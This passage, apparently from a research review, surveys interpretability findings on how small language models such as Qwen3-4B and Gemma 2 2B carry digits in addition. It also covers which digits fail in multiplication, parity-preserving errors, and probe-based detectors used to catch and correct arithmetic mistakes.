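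With noise of that size, the model would almost never wrongly carry for 5678+1122, where Φ is 0.8. It would do so about 4% of the time for 5678+1234, where Φ is 0.912, and about 42% of the time for 5678+1312, where Φ is 0.99. The noise in the estimate grew to 0.12 when the model added four numbers and 0.25 when it added five.

The sum of the digits within a column seems to be more reliable. Wen and colleagues fitted one probe to the last digit of the column's sum and another to Φ, then combined the two readings to choose each digit of the answer. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the reading of Φ with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the column-sum reading with its true value raised it only to 90.5%. Qwen3-4B thus appears to combine a fairly exact column sum with a rough estimate of everything to its right. This is a form of range-finding applied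 to one digit at a time rather than to the whole answer.

They also pushed the final layer's activations along a direction that leads from states with a lower carry to states with a higher one. Answers near a threshold needed a smaller push to change than answers far from one. This adds little evidence about how the model calculates the carry, because the direction also leads from states where the model writes 4 to states where it writes 5. Pushing along it so late in the network should favour 5 however the model calculated the carry.

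A model could also make borderline errors if it used only the next column to the right to determine whether to carry. That column settles the carry unless its two digits add up to exactly 9, when the carry depends on columns further right. Bie and colleagues mention earlier work on smaller models that attributes errors to such chains of carries. Their own error classes can't separate this explanation from a noisy estimate, because the classes are based on the column's total after any carry into it. Columns where the two digits add up to 10 could separate them. A model that uses only the next column should get all of these right, whereas an estimate should often fail if the digits that follow are small, as in 5500+1500.

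Bie and colleagues also found that borderline carries fail roughly independently. If each one fails with probability p, a model gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure rate of 1% would make about 14% of sums with 15 borderline carries wrong, and such sums typically have about 75 digits. The observed position of the first carry error mostly fits this rule, although several models made fewer errors near the end of the answer. This suggests that the model decides each carry separately, but it doesn't show how. Even if the chance of an error depended on the following digits, as Wen and colleagues propose, it would still average out to a roughly constant rate over random problems.

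Models also make these errors when they write out calculations. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) lists wrong carries at column sums of 9 and 10 among the typical errors of small models that had learned to write out four-digit multiplications. So when GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro gets a borderline carry wrong, we can't tell from the answer whether the model made the mistake in one pass or in hidden written steps.

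### Which digits fail in multiplication

A log code should suit multiplication because adding the logs of two numbers gives the log of their product, as on a slide rule. If a model estimated a product this way and worked out the last digits separately, it should usually get the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, from 1-digit × 1-digit to 3-digit × 4-digit. The prompt contained only the calculation, and the models had at most ten tokens for the answer, so they could hardly write out any steps. Qwen3.5-2B solved 56.4% of the problems, and its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%.

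Bolton and colleagues' counts for Qwen3.5-2B imply that the model gets the middle digits wrong, though they don't present their results in those terms. With operands of up to two digits, the model gave about 3,000 wrong answers, and the tens digit was wrong in 2,920 of them. In products of two three-digit numbers, it gave about 2,200 wrong answers, and the hundreds digit was wrong in 1,670 of them. The tens digit was wrong in only about 14% of those answers.

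The digits that Qwen3.5-2B most often gets wrong are also the hardest to calculate in long multiplication, so their position doesn't favour a log code. With two two-digit numbers, the tens column combines two products of digits, while the units and hundreds columns each have one. With two three-digit numbers, the hundreds column combines three products, more than any other column.

The small average error doesn't favour a log code either. Products of two two-digit numbers average about 3,000, and getting the tens digit wrong by 2 to 4 changes the product by about 1%, so an average error of 1.1% can come from single wrong digits even if the model doesn't estimate the product's size. A log code of fixed precision would give about the same percentage error for short and long products, but an average over all lengths can't show whether this happens.

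### Errors that keep a digit odd or even

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of cases. Random errors would match about 44% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. For 36×59 = 2124, the model would be much more likely to write 2104 or 2144 than 2114 or 2134.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than the digit itself, and link this to the periodic components that others have found in number representations. A component with a period of 20 on the whole product would explain the result, because 2124 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, while 2114 and 2134 leave 14. A component with a period of 2 can't distinguish these numbers, because all three are even. Combined with a rough estimate, the component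 with a period of 20 would lead to misses of exactly 20, just as a correct last digit leads to misses of exactly 10. Feucht and colleagues found a period of 20 for sums in Llama 3.1 8B.

A digit code could also produce the pattern if it stored whether each digit is odd or even separately from the digit's exact value. Patching the activations of Qwen3.5-2B might distinguish these explanations, but Bolton and colleagues studied only the answers.

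The pattern may not hold across models. It was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, and in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 67.9%. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed no sign of it, but they solved under 30% of the problems, so many of their answers may have been close to guesses.

Most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits in the highest columns were off by 1, including 64% of those in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column. Either a carry mistake or a slightly wrong estimate would produce this pattern. Wen and colleagues' formula for carries fit the errors in products of two two-digit numbers worse than a constant error rate did, with an R² of −1.74. That doesn't rule out noisy carries, because a carry in multiplication combines several products and can be much larger than in addition, up to 17 for 99×99.

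Recent large models make far fewer errors on products of this size, even without written steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplication problems right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7%, though selection effects may have influenced both figures. These accuracies don't show how the models fail, and the detailed error counts for large commercial models still come from older ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

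### When the right digit is readable but the answer is wrong

A model that gives a wrong answer may still encode the right one. To test this in Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues selected 800 three-digit additions, including many that the model got wrong. They recorded the activations at the "=", just before the answer, and fitted two sets of probes for the hundreds digit. One set predicted the digit the model was about to write, and the other predicted the correct digit.

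In the last layers, both sets of probes were right more than 90% of the time, so the activations contain information about both digits when they differ. This held for circular probes, for probes with a separate weighted sum for each digit, and for small neural networks. Phi-3, which uses a different tokenizer, gave similar results.

A probe that predicted the hundreds digit with a single weighted sum failed in every layer. A value code for the sum should usually reveal this digit, which follows from the sum's approximate size, but the failure is only weak evidence against such a code. Sun and colleagues fitted more than 2,000 weights to 560 examples, with the same small penalty of 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues used, so the probe could easily have fitted noise. The model also got many of the examples wrong, and in those the sum may have been too close to a multiple of 100 for its approximate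 size to determine the digit.

The probes might have added the operands themselves instead of finding an answer that the model had calculated. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the operands' digits at layer 5, which they did with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the answer worked well only in much later layers, so having the operands available wasn't enough for them to work. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result rather than read a clean copy of the right answer from the model.

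Wen and colleagues' account explains how one activation can point to two digits. Suppose Φ is 0.98 but the model's noisy value is 1.01. The model then carries and writes a digit that is 1 too high. A probe can read that digit from the activation. If it can also detect that the value is barely above the carry threshold, it could predict the digit below, which is the right one, even though the model had never selected it.

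### Detecting and correcting errors

Sun and colleagues also built detectors that predict whether the model's hundreds digit will be correct. The simplest compares the two probes and reports an error if they disagree. Most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%. Detectors trained on plain additions were about 85% accurate, without further training, on the addition steps in Gemma 2 2B's written solutions to word problems.

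These figures come from test sets in which about half the answers were wrong. In ordinary use, Gemma 2 2B gets about 1% of such additions wrong. At that rate, if a detector caught 95% of the errors and flagged 5% of the correct answers, only about one flag in six would mark a real error.

Sun and colleagues then used a detector to correct the written solutions. When it flagged a step, they added a note that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. The model corrected 21 (11.8%) of the 178 wrong steps that the detector flagged, and all 22 correct steps flagged by mistake stayed correct. When the note instead described the step as definitely wrong, the model corrected only 9.0% of the errors and made one of the correct steps wrong.

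Wen and colleagues found that redoing a step was even less reliable in other models, fixing 0.08% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B, 8% in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Gemma 3 4B. Replacing the model's digit with one calculated from the probes' estimates of the column sum and Φ worked better. When they did this only where no plausible carry could explain the model's digit, they corrected 30% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B and kept 98% of the right ones, which raised the share of completely correct sums from 28% to 32%. A stricter rule allowed only the carry obtained by rounding the probe's estimate of Φ down. It corrected 44% of the wrong digits but changed so many right ones that the share of completely correct sums fell to 23%.
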